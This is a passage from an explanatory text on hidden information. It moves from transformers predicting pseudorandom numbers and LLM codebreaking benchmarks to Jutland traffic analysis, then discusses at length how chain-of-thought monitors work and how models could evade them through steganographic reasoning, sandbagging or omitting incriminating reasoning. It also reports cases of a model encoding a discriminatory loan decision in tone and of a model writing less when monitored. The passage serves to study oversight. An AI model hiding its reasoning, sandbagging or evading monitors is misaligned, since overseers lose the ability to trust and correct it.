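where "mod m" means the remainder after division by m. With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a first number of 1, the sequence begins 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14. It looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by four repeat the pattern 1, 0, 3, 2. When m is a power of two and the sequence takes as long as possible to repeat, the k-th binary digit from the right repeats every 2ᵏ steps.

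Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next number in such sequences from the earlier ones. The test sequences used values of a and c that did not appear in training.

When m stayed fixed at 2,048, a single-layer network learned to use the repeating digits. To predict a number, it copied the lowest k digits from the number 2ᵏ steps earlier, where 2ᵏ was the largest power of two that the sequence so far allowed. It used other earlier numbers to work out the higher digits. Its accuracy jumped each time the sequence's length reached a power of two.

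Networks with two layers learned generators with a fixed modulus m as large as 2³². The number of earlier terms they needed grew as about m^(1/4), so a modulus 16 times larger required about twice as many. When m also varied, the networks needed at least three layers, and Tao and colleagues showed success only for m up to about 2¹⁶. These networks estimated m from the largest number they had seen. When the researchers replaced this estimate inside a network with one from a sequence whose modulus was 1,024, many of the network's predictions fell below 1,024.

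Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble the result of the same calculation and output only part of it. NumPy, a widely used software library, uses one by default. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks of up to about 50 million parameters on small versions. The networks exceeded 90 per cent accuracy after seeing about ½√m outputs, where m is the modulus. That is 128 outputs for m = 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for m = 2²², the largest modulus in the study. In a related test with m = 2¹⁶, the network saw only the top bit of each number in an ordinary congruential sequence and still predicted the 256th bit correctly 95 per cent of the time.

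Networks were hard to train from scratch on larger generators. With m = 2²⁰, a network trained this way predicted the 640th number correctly only 4 per cent of the time after 75,000 training steps. Networks that started from one already trained on a smaller generator did much better. Larger generators also require longer sequences. NumPy's generator has a 128-bit internal state, and if the same trend continued, a network would need ½√(2¹²⁸) = 2⁶³ outputs, or about nine billion billion.

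That figure reflects the method more than the generator. Tao and Barkeshli describe an attack that Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues published in 2020, which recovers the state of a full-size generator of this type from 64 outputs in at most about 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires the multiplier a, which the transformers did not have, but it succeeds at a scale far beyond what they can handle. Neither transformer study tested a cryptographically secure generator, which Tao and Barkeshli left for future work. If a network failed on one, that would be weak evidence of security, since networks also fail on generators that people can break.

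### Language models as codebreakers

A language model given a ciphertext has to recognise the cipher as well as undo it. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes a 2023 test in which models such as GPT-4 unscrambled 77 per cent of simple ciphers. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) set a stricter test of 2,358 problems with nine ciphers. In each problem, the model saw three plaintexts with their ciphertexts and had to recover a fourth plaintext with every character correct.

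The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45 per cent of the problems, and OpenAI's o1 solved 41 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 83 per cent on ROT13, which shifts every letter by 13 places. No model exceeded 7.25 per cent on the Vigenère cipher, which shifts letters by amounts that depend on a repeating keyword. Anyone with an example of plaintext and its ciphertext can find that keyword by subtracting the plaintext letters from the ciphertext letters. The models therefore failed because they did not reason carefully about letters, not because the ciphers are strong. All the tested models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

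*Rashid* (2026) gave the model less help, disguising texts with a substitution cipher and not revealing the original language. The model consistently guessed English when the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, though it often recognised Polish. The researchers concluded that language models are far from able to undo such a cipher when they don't know the language. They wanted this result because they were testing how well models learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt, and they attribute whatever success the models had to language learning. A substitution cipher leaves the grammar and the repetition of words intact, so a learner can begin to use the disguised language without recovering any of the original words.

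Training a model on one type of cipher greatly helps it decrypt that type. *Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment* (2026) trained smaller networks on homophonic ciphers, which give a letter several possible substitutes and so make letter counts less revealing. The networks decrypted artificial historical texts with high accuracy, even when the texts contained errors. But they worked within a shared key space, and the paper left independent key spaces to future work, so the results don't show that the networks could decrypt a text with an unrelated key.

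Current models do much better when they can write and run programs. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the source code of modern ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes, most of them entries in public competitions to choose a standard. A model had to write a program that won a security game, and the benchmark tested the program on fresh keys. Of 49 schemes with known practical attacks, each model broke between 32 (65 per cent, GLM-5.2) and 42 (86 per cent, Claude Mythos 5).

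The models might have remembered these attacks from their training data, so Fluri and colleagues tested them on AIMer, a signature scheme for which an efficient attack appeared only in May 2026, after that data ended. Four of the six models tested recovered the secret under at least one of the test conditions.

For another 142 schemes, the researchers knew of no attack that was practical enough to run in the benchmark. The models broke 14 of these at full strength, ten because of programming errors and two because of vague specifications. The other two had design flaws that, as far as the researchers know, had not been reported before. In SpoC, an encryption scheme, one scrambling step disappears if the message is empty. Two models independently found that this reveals the entire 128-bit key after two queries. KINDI, a key-exchange scheme, depended on a security proof that contained an error.

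AES was among the 142 schemes, and no model broke it at full strength. The results are only a lower limit on what AI systems can do, because the safeguards of two newer models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, blocked the tests. The results also show how the limits on learning can fail in practice, since the theorems apply to secure schemes and a model that reads the source code may discover that a particular scheme isn't secure.

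### What a model can learn about a world of secrets

Even when a cipher is secure, a model can learn to recognise ciphertext and predict where it will appear. People often send encrypted email as a block of text that uses only 64 different characters, each stored in eight bits. A model trained on an archive of such email will learn how a block begins and ends, how long its lines are and which characters can occur. It can then encode each character in about six bits instead of eight, but it can't do appreciably better.

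A model can also use the sizes, times and addresses that encryption leaves visible to learn who uses encryption, when and how much. It might find that a law firm encrypts most of its mail to clients and almost none to its stationery supplier. Replies, meetings and payments that follow a message are further evidence of its purpose. Some secrets come out later, when a company publishes its results or a government opens its archives. A model can then learn what similar messages are usually about without decrypting them.

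What the outsider lacks can be stated exactly. Let E be a later event, M the hidden message and O everything the outsider can see. With a one-time pad, the message would reduce the outsider's uncertainty about the event by an average of

I(E; M | O) = H(E | O) − H(E | O, M).

For the admiral who chooses among four courses, this is two bits per broadcast. If he had only two courses and chose north nine times out of ten, it would be 0.47 bits, and an outsider who always guessed north would usually be right. Learning a secret therefore improves predictions less when the people who keep it behave predictably. When a model of their habits leaves several possibilities open, reading the message may be the only way to tell which is correct.

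### Wireless traffic before Jutland

Intelligence services use the term traffic analysis for the study of who sends messages, when, from where and how often. The British used it before the Battle of Jutland in 1916, with one notable success and one serious mistake.

On 30 May, British direction-finding stations noticed that the signals of a German warship at Wilhelmshaven were coming from a slightly different direction. The change was only about 1.5 degrees. Seen from the east coast of England, some 440 kilometres away, it corresponded to a movement of about

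440 × tan 1.5° ≈ 11.5 kilometres,

which suggested that the ship had left its berth and moved down the river towards the sea. The operators didn't have to read a word of the signals to work this out. The First Sea Lord of the time later credited the bearings with a large part in the decision to send out the British fleet. The Admiralty also had partly decrypted messages that pointed to an operation, so the bearings weren't its only evidence. The British put to sea that evening, before the Germans did.

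In harbour, the German commander, Reinhard Scheer, used the call sign DK. When he sailed early the next morning, he used a different call sign and left DK to a station on shore. The Admiralty's director of operations asked his codebreakers where direction finding placed DK, and they correctly answered Wilhelmshaven. He wrongly concluded that Scheer was still in port, and shortly after midday the Admiralty told the British commander, John Jellicoe, that the German flagship was there.

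The codebreakers knew about this habit, but the director hadn't asked them what the signal meant. If the German fleet was at sea one day in 20, and DK came from Wilhelmshaven every day, then hearing DK from there would leave the probability that Scheer was at sea at 1/20. Other evidence had already raised that probability a great deal, and the signal was no reason to lower it. A model that learned only from days in harbour would have made the same mistake, because on those days the call sign and the flagship were always in the same place.

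Jellicoe saw no need to hurry, and the two fleets met that afternoon. The error also damaged his trust in the Admiralty's intelligence, which helps explain why he gave little weight that night to an accurate report, based on decrypted messages, of Scheer's course home.

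## Monitoring AI systems that could hide information

Developers who monitor AI systems can read what a system writes but can't be sure they have understood all of it. Many AI models now write a chain of thought, a working text in which they plan and calculate before they answer or act. People, or more often other AI models, read this text for signs of an intent to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this practice alongside other safety methods, but warns that it may be fragile.

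Chain-of-thought monitoring could fail through steganographic reasoning, in which a model works on one topic in text that appears to be about another. The monitor would then read a complete and sensible chain of thought but miss the hidden reasoning.

### What no test of the text can find

No test of the text alone can detect hidden messages if text containing them has exactly the same probability distribution as text without them, as in Cachin's perfectly secure systems. A language model makes such a match possible because it gives the exact probability of every next word.

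A model that hid its reasoning imperfectly might still escape notice. To detect small differences, a monitor needs a trusted cover distribution, and nobody has one for the reasoning of AI systems. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that collecting one is circular, because a developer would first have to know which examples of reasoning are innocent. Examples from another model may not help either, since normal reasoning varies greatly with training.

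Strange wording is an unreliable sign of hidden information, because training can produce it by accident and a well-hidden message looks normal. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, sometimes used words so oddly in its chain of thought that researchers couldn't tell whether it was encoding something. Inspecting the network instead of its text can also fail in the worst case, because under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trained network can have behaviour that no efficient test reveals.

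### Usable information and the steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues propose to measure what a message enables its reader to do. People hide messages for a purpose, such as coordinating an escape, so a reader who can decode one should make better decisions with it than a reader who can't. Their account has four roles:

- The sender writes a message, Z.
- The receiver reads the message and may know how to decode it.
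- The sentinel is a trusted agent about as able as the receiver, but without the code.
- The auditor, who corresponds to Simmons's warden, gives the receiver and the sentinel the same task and compares how much the message helps each of them.

When the suspect message is a chain of thought, the same model is both sender and receiver, because it later uses the notes it writes.

The auditor's task consists of a question X, a correct answer Y and a rule for scoring responses. Write U(Y | X) for the best average score an agent can get from the question alone, and U(Y | X, Z) for the best it can get with the message as well. The usable information in the message is the improvement:

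I(Z → Y) = U(Y | X, Z) − U(Y | X).

Unlike Shannon's measure, usable information depends on the reader, so a message in French has none for an agent who reads only English. The steganographic gap is the difference between the two readers:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

where I_rec is the information usable by the receiver and I_sen the information usable by the sentinel. If the score is accuracy, the gap is in percentage points. Dividing it by I_rec gives a normalised gap, 1 − I_sen / I_rec. This is 0 if the message helps both equally and 1 if it helps only the receiver.

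Suppose an auditor suspects that a model's chains of thought on a set of logic puzzles contain hidden information. The auditor asks the model and a sentinel to answer each puzzle immediately, first without the chain of thought and then with it. Later the auditor repeats the test with a stronger sentinel. The accuracies below are invented.

| Agent | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Usable information | Gap | Normalised gap |
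|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 40% | 90% | 50 points | – | – |
| First sentinel | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 30 points | 0.60 |
| Stronger sentinel | 45% | 92% | 47 points | 3 points | 0.06 |

The first comparison seems to show that the model is hiding information, since the sentinel can't use three-fifths of the text's value. The second has two possible explanations. The model may have hidden nothing and the first sentinel couldn't follow the argument, or the stronger sentinel may have worked out the code. Either way, the auditor now has a trusted agent that can use nearly everything in the text.

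This approach can expose even a perfectly hidden message. For example, an admiral might hide one of four equally likely courses in a weather report with exactly the statistics of an ordinary one. Studying the reports would reveal nothing. But a captain who knows the code can name the course every time, while an equally able officer without it is right a quarter of the time, a gap of 75 percentage points. The size of the gap reflects how much the hidden information matters rather than how long the message is, so two bits are enough here.

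The auditor must be able to show both agents the same message, observe their responses somewhere safe, and see the effects during the test. An enemy captain wouldn't cooperate with this, but developers can meet the first two conditions with an AI model because they can run copies of it as often as they like in an isolated environment. They can't meet the third if the model acts on the hidden information only much later.

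### Experiments with the gap

Because current models have little ability to hide reasoning, Anwar and colleagues created their own examples. In the first experiment, a mid-sized open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and a coin-tracking task. The receiver saw the reasoning as written. The sentinel, a copy of the same model, saw a version in which each word had probability p of being encoded with the ROT13 cipher. As p went from 0 to 1, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 to 1.

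A smaller sentinel with 3 billion parameters produced negative gaps when little of the text was in cipher. It was worse at the problems to begin with, so the reasoning helped it more than it helped the receiver. The experiment confirms that the measure responds to lost information, but it provides little evidence about real steganography, because anyone could see that the sentinel's text was in code.

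The second experiment trained three models on the coin task: one that reasoned in ordinary words, one that learned two codewords and one that learned four. When each model served as its own sentinel, the normalised gap was about zero. With the ordinary model as sentinel, the gap was 0.92 for the four-codeword model and 0.70 for the two-codeword model. With the two-codeword model as sentinel for the four-codeword model, it was 0.29. The sentinel lacked two codewords in both the 0.70 and 0.29 pairings, so counting unfamiliar words would not have predicted the difference between them.

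In a third test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 samples of reasoning in cipher, then asked various sentinels to recover a secret from what it wrote. The gap grew with training for every sentinel, but it was smaller for those based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on GPT-5, the more advanced model. The researchers suggest that models from one family may be partly able to decode each other's text, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards limited its performance.

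The result also depends on the auditor's question. When the auditor asked for the answers to mathematics problems, the gap stayed near zero, because ROT13 leaves digits unchanged and the digits were enough to find the answers. When the auditor asked whether the same texts mentioned being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply as more words were enciphered.

Sentinels with more time to think recovered the codewords more often, which narrowed the gap. A separate model almost closed the gap by rewriting the reasoning. It was trained to make the reasoning usable by the sentinel without making it less useful to the receiver.

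A gap of zero doesn't show that the text is honest. In another of the experiments, a model learned to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary. In its training data, English applicants were always rejected and Welsh ones always accepted, and the training penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to signal the decision through the tone of the summary. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy, whereas the legitimate rule, that income should exceed expenses, would have given 70 per cent. A sentinel without this training could predict the decision from the summary as well as the receiver, at about 88 per cent, so there was no positive gap. Anwar and colleagues don't count this as steganography, because any capable model can read the tone, but a bank would still want to know that the model was discriminating by nationality.

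### The need for an equally able sentinel

The measure depends mainly on having a sentinel as capable as the receiver. With a weaker one, a positive gap may mean only that the text is difficult. Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several sentinels, since a gap that persists with very capable ones is better evidence of hiding. But the developer of the world's most capable model has no more capable sentinel to try. An older model may be too weak, and a model closely related to the receiver may already be able to decode the text, so the gap disappears even though people still can't read the text.

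The auditor also has to get the best performance out of both agents. If the sentinel underperforms, the auditor sees hiding where there is none, and if the receiver underperforms, the auditor may miss real hiding. A receiver that recognises the test could underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evasion of this kind is possible, but Anwar and colleagues argue that the receiver would have to match the sentinel's score to close the gap, and that the auditor can make this harder by keeping the sentinel's identity secret or using several sentinels.

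An auditor who asks the wrong question will find nothing. The formula also has little to measure when a model can do the task without its chain of thought, because I_rec is then close to zero.

### Rewriting the reasoning in other words

Roger's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes an earlier test that doesn't need a sentinel. The test rewords a model's reasoning and checks whether the reworded version is as useful to the model. If the model had hidden information in its choice of words or layout, rewording should destroy some of it.

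Roger took 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had reached correct answers to math problems, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rewrite them in a more standard style. He then trained the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had not yet learned to reason at length, on either the originals or the rewritten versions. If the originals had depended on a code in the wording, the model trained on the rewritten versions should have done worse than the one trained on the originals.

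The two versions scored almost the same on 1,500 attempts at problems from a standard mathematics test. Training the model to write nothing before its answer, or to count from 1 to 3,000, gave poor results, so the content of the reasoning mattered. A rough calculation in the discussion under the post limits how much the model could have been hiding. If rewording removed at least a fifth of any hidden code, the code's total benefit was at most five times the observed difference, or about seven percentage points. Reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points. A five-point difference in a future model would be much more worrying, because hidden reasoning could then account for 25 points by the same arithmetic.

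The test would miss a code that survives rewording, such as one carried by the meaning of the text rather than its wording. It would also miss a code that the base model failed to learn from 10,000 examples, because neither version would benefit from it. It could also give a false alarm if the rewording drops a necessary step or uses an unfamiliar style. Rewording each passage while the model is still working would be a more direct test, but it distracts the model. Asking for the reasoning in separate blocks, even without rewording, cut accuracy by 7 per cent.

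Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and a model has little reason to conceal anything when it does mathematics. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and was at that time the only leading developer to have publicly reported an evaluation meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

### The evidence in late 2026

In March 2026, the outlook for monitoring was fairly good. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models usually failed when told to reason in a particular way, for example without using a certain word. A model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3 per cent of cases when its chain of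 thought was 10,000 characters long, and most of the more than 13 models tested succeeded less than a tenth of the time overall.

Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5.

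OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) of how well Astra solves mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a problem that takes about 31 minutes of work, up from less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, though Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it succeeds.

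OpenAI found in its tests that Astra sometimes wrote much less when it knew a monitor was reading its chain of thought. Monitors that also saw its actions generally did much better than those that saw only the reasoning. Sandbagging was an exception, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. This matters for the steganographic gap, which relies on the receiver doing its best.

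OpenAI found no evidence of steganographic reasoning. When a task required a chain of thought, Astra did not seem able to hide that reasoning from a monitor with access to both the text and the actions. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning.

*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, disputes this inference, arguing that a model could use its chain of thought for the harmless parts of a harmful plan and work out the rest internally. The objection is sound, because a chain of thought can omit something without containing a code. The commentary also points out that the monitor in OpenAI's test knew what kind of hidden task to look for.

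Tests of a model's text also miss reasoning that the model never writes down, because there is no message to decode. OpenAI's Astra uses a looped architecture, which passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more computation between words. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent. They feared that other companies would extend the technique until people couldn't follow any of a model's reasoning.

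Newer publications point in the same direction. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indirect signs of trouble: how much models can do without a chain of thought, and how well they can control one. Better base models and some architecture changes increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, could increase control, as could training on text written by other models. The March study had found that one kind of reinforcement learning reduced control, so the effect seems to depend on the details. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect but expects monitoring to become harder as models improve. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make systems possible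 to monitor are weakening.

Giving a monitor more text doesn't always help it catch violations. In an AISI simulation described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full chain of thought. The reasoning may have supplied a plausible excuse, but OpenAI did not publish an explanation. It also did not publish the number of records, so the figures may not hold elsewhere. AISI also warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, which would make them poor monitors of each other.

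### Worst case and typical case

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the worst case, in which a model hides its reasoning perfectly. This is possible in theory, but that doesn't show that ordinary training would produce such a model. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) gave early arguments on both sides in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They thought that encoded reasoning might be very hard to learn because it rarely appears in training text. Models of the time probably didn't use it, since the exact phrasing of their reasoning made little difference to their answers. But Roger and Greenblatt also taught a model a simple code in a toy task, and the model used it successfully.

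Skaf and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, that penalising certain text in a model's reasoning can teach the model to encode that text and go on using it. Anwar and colleagues describe an earlier version of the loan experiment, run by another group, in which the model first signalled through tone, as theirs did. After much more training, it switched to a private code that an untrained model couldn't read as well.

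The best evidence that strong hiding is difficult comes from Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. They distinguish three abilities that earlier work often ran together:

- passing on a known piece of information inside ordinary text,
- reasoning in a code that is obviously a code,
- reasoning step by step inside text that looks innocent.

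Only the last is steganographic reasoning in their sense. By this standard, the models that Skaf and colleagues trained avoided certain words but did not disguise that they were reasoning about the task.

Schulz and colleagues gave models a suitable code and tried to teach them all three abilities. None of eight leading models gained anything from reasoning inside innocent text when given only instructions and examples. A model with 35 billion parameters learned to pass on hidden information almost perfectly after about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. When it had to calculate what to hide as it went along, it got only 69 per cent of the values right after 760 steps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It encoded the first value correctly but was close to guessing from the third, which suggests that it worked out the beginning internally and couldn't use its own hidden notes to continue.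 Training directly on correct examples sometimes succeeded, but took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as teaching a model to pass on hidden information.

The one exception was a task whose ordinary answers contain many arbitrary choices. On this task, GPT-5.5 was the only one of nine models to succeed without training. It got 92 per cent of the hidden problems right, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer without working. The 35-billion-parameter model learned to encode every value within about 20 steps. These results fit the theory of covers, in which a good cover is both unpredictable and easy to model.

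Schulz and colleagues note that nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a model the public uses. They give three possible explanations: training rarely rewards it, models can't control their chains of thought well enough, or the skill is hard to learn. Astra's results make the explanation about control less likely. Developers can make training less likely to reward steganography by not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, since a penalty can teach the model to conceal the same thoughts.

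The third explanation may also weaken as models grow. In most of the training runs, Schulz and colleagues rewarded each correctly hidden value, which is more help than a model would normally get. When they rewarded only the final answer on the convenient task, the 35-billion-parameter model never did better than guessing, but a 397-billion-parameter model got every answer right by step 30. It had started to use the code for its calculations without being rewarded for doing so. The failures of smaller models are therefore weak evidence about larger ones, and a developer who relies on hidden reasoning being difficult would have to retest that with each new model.
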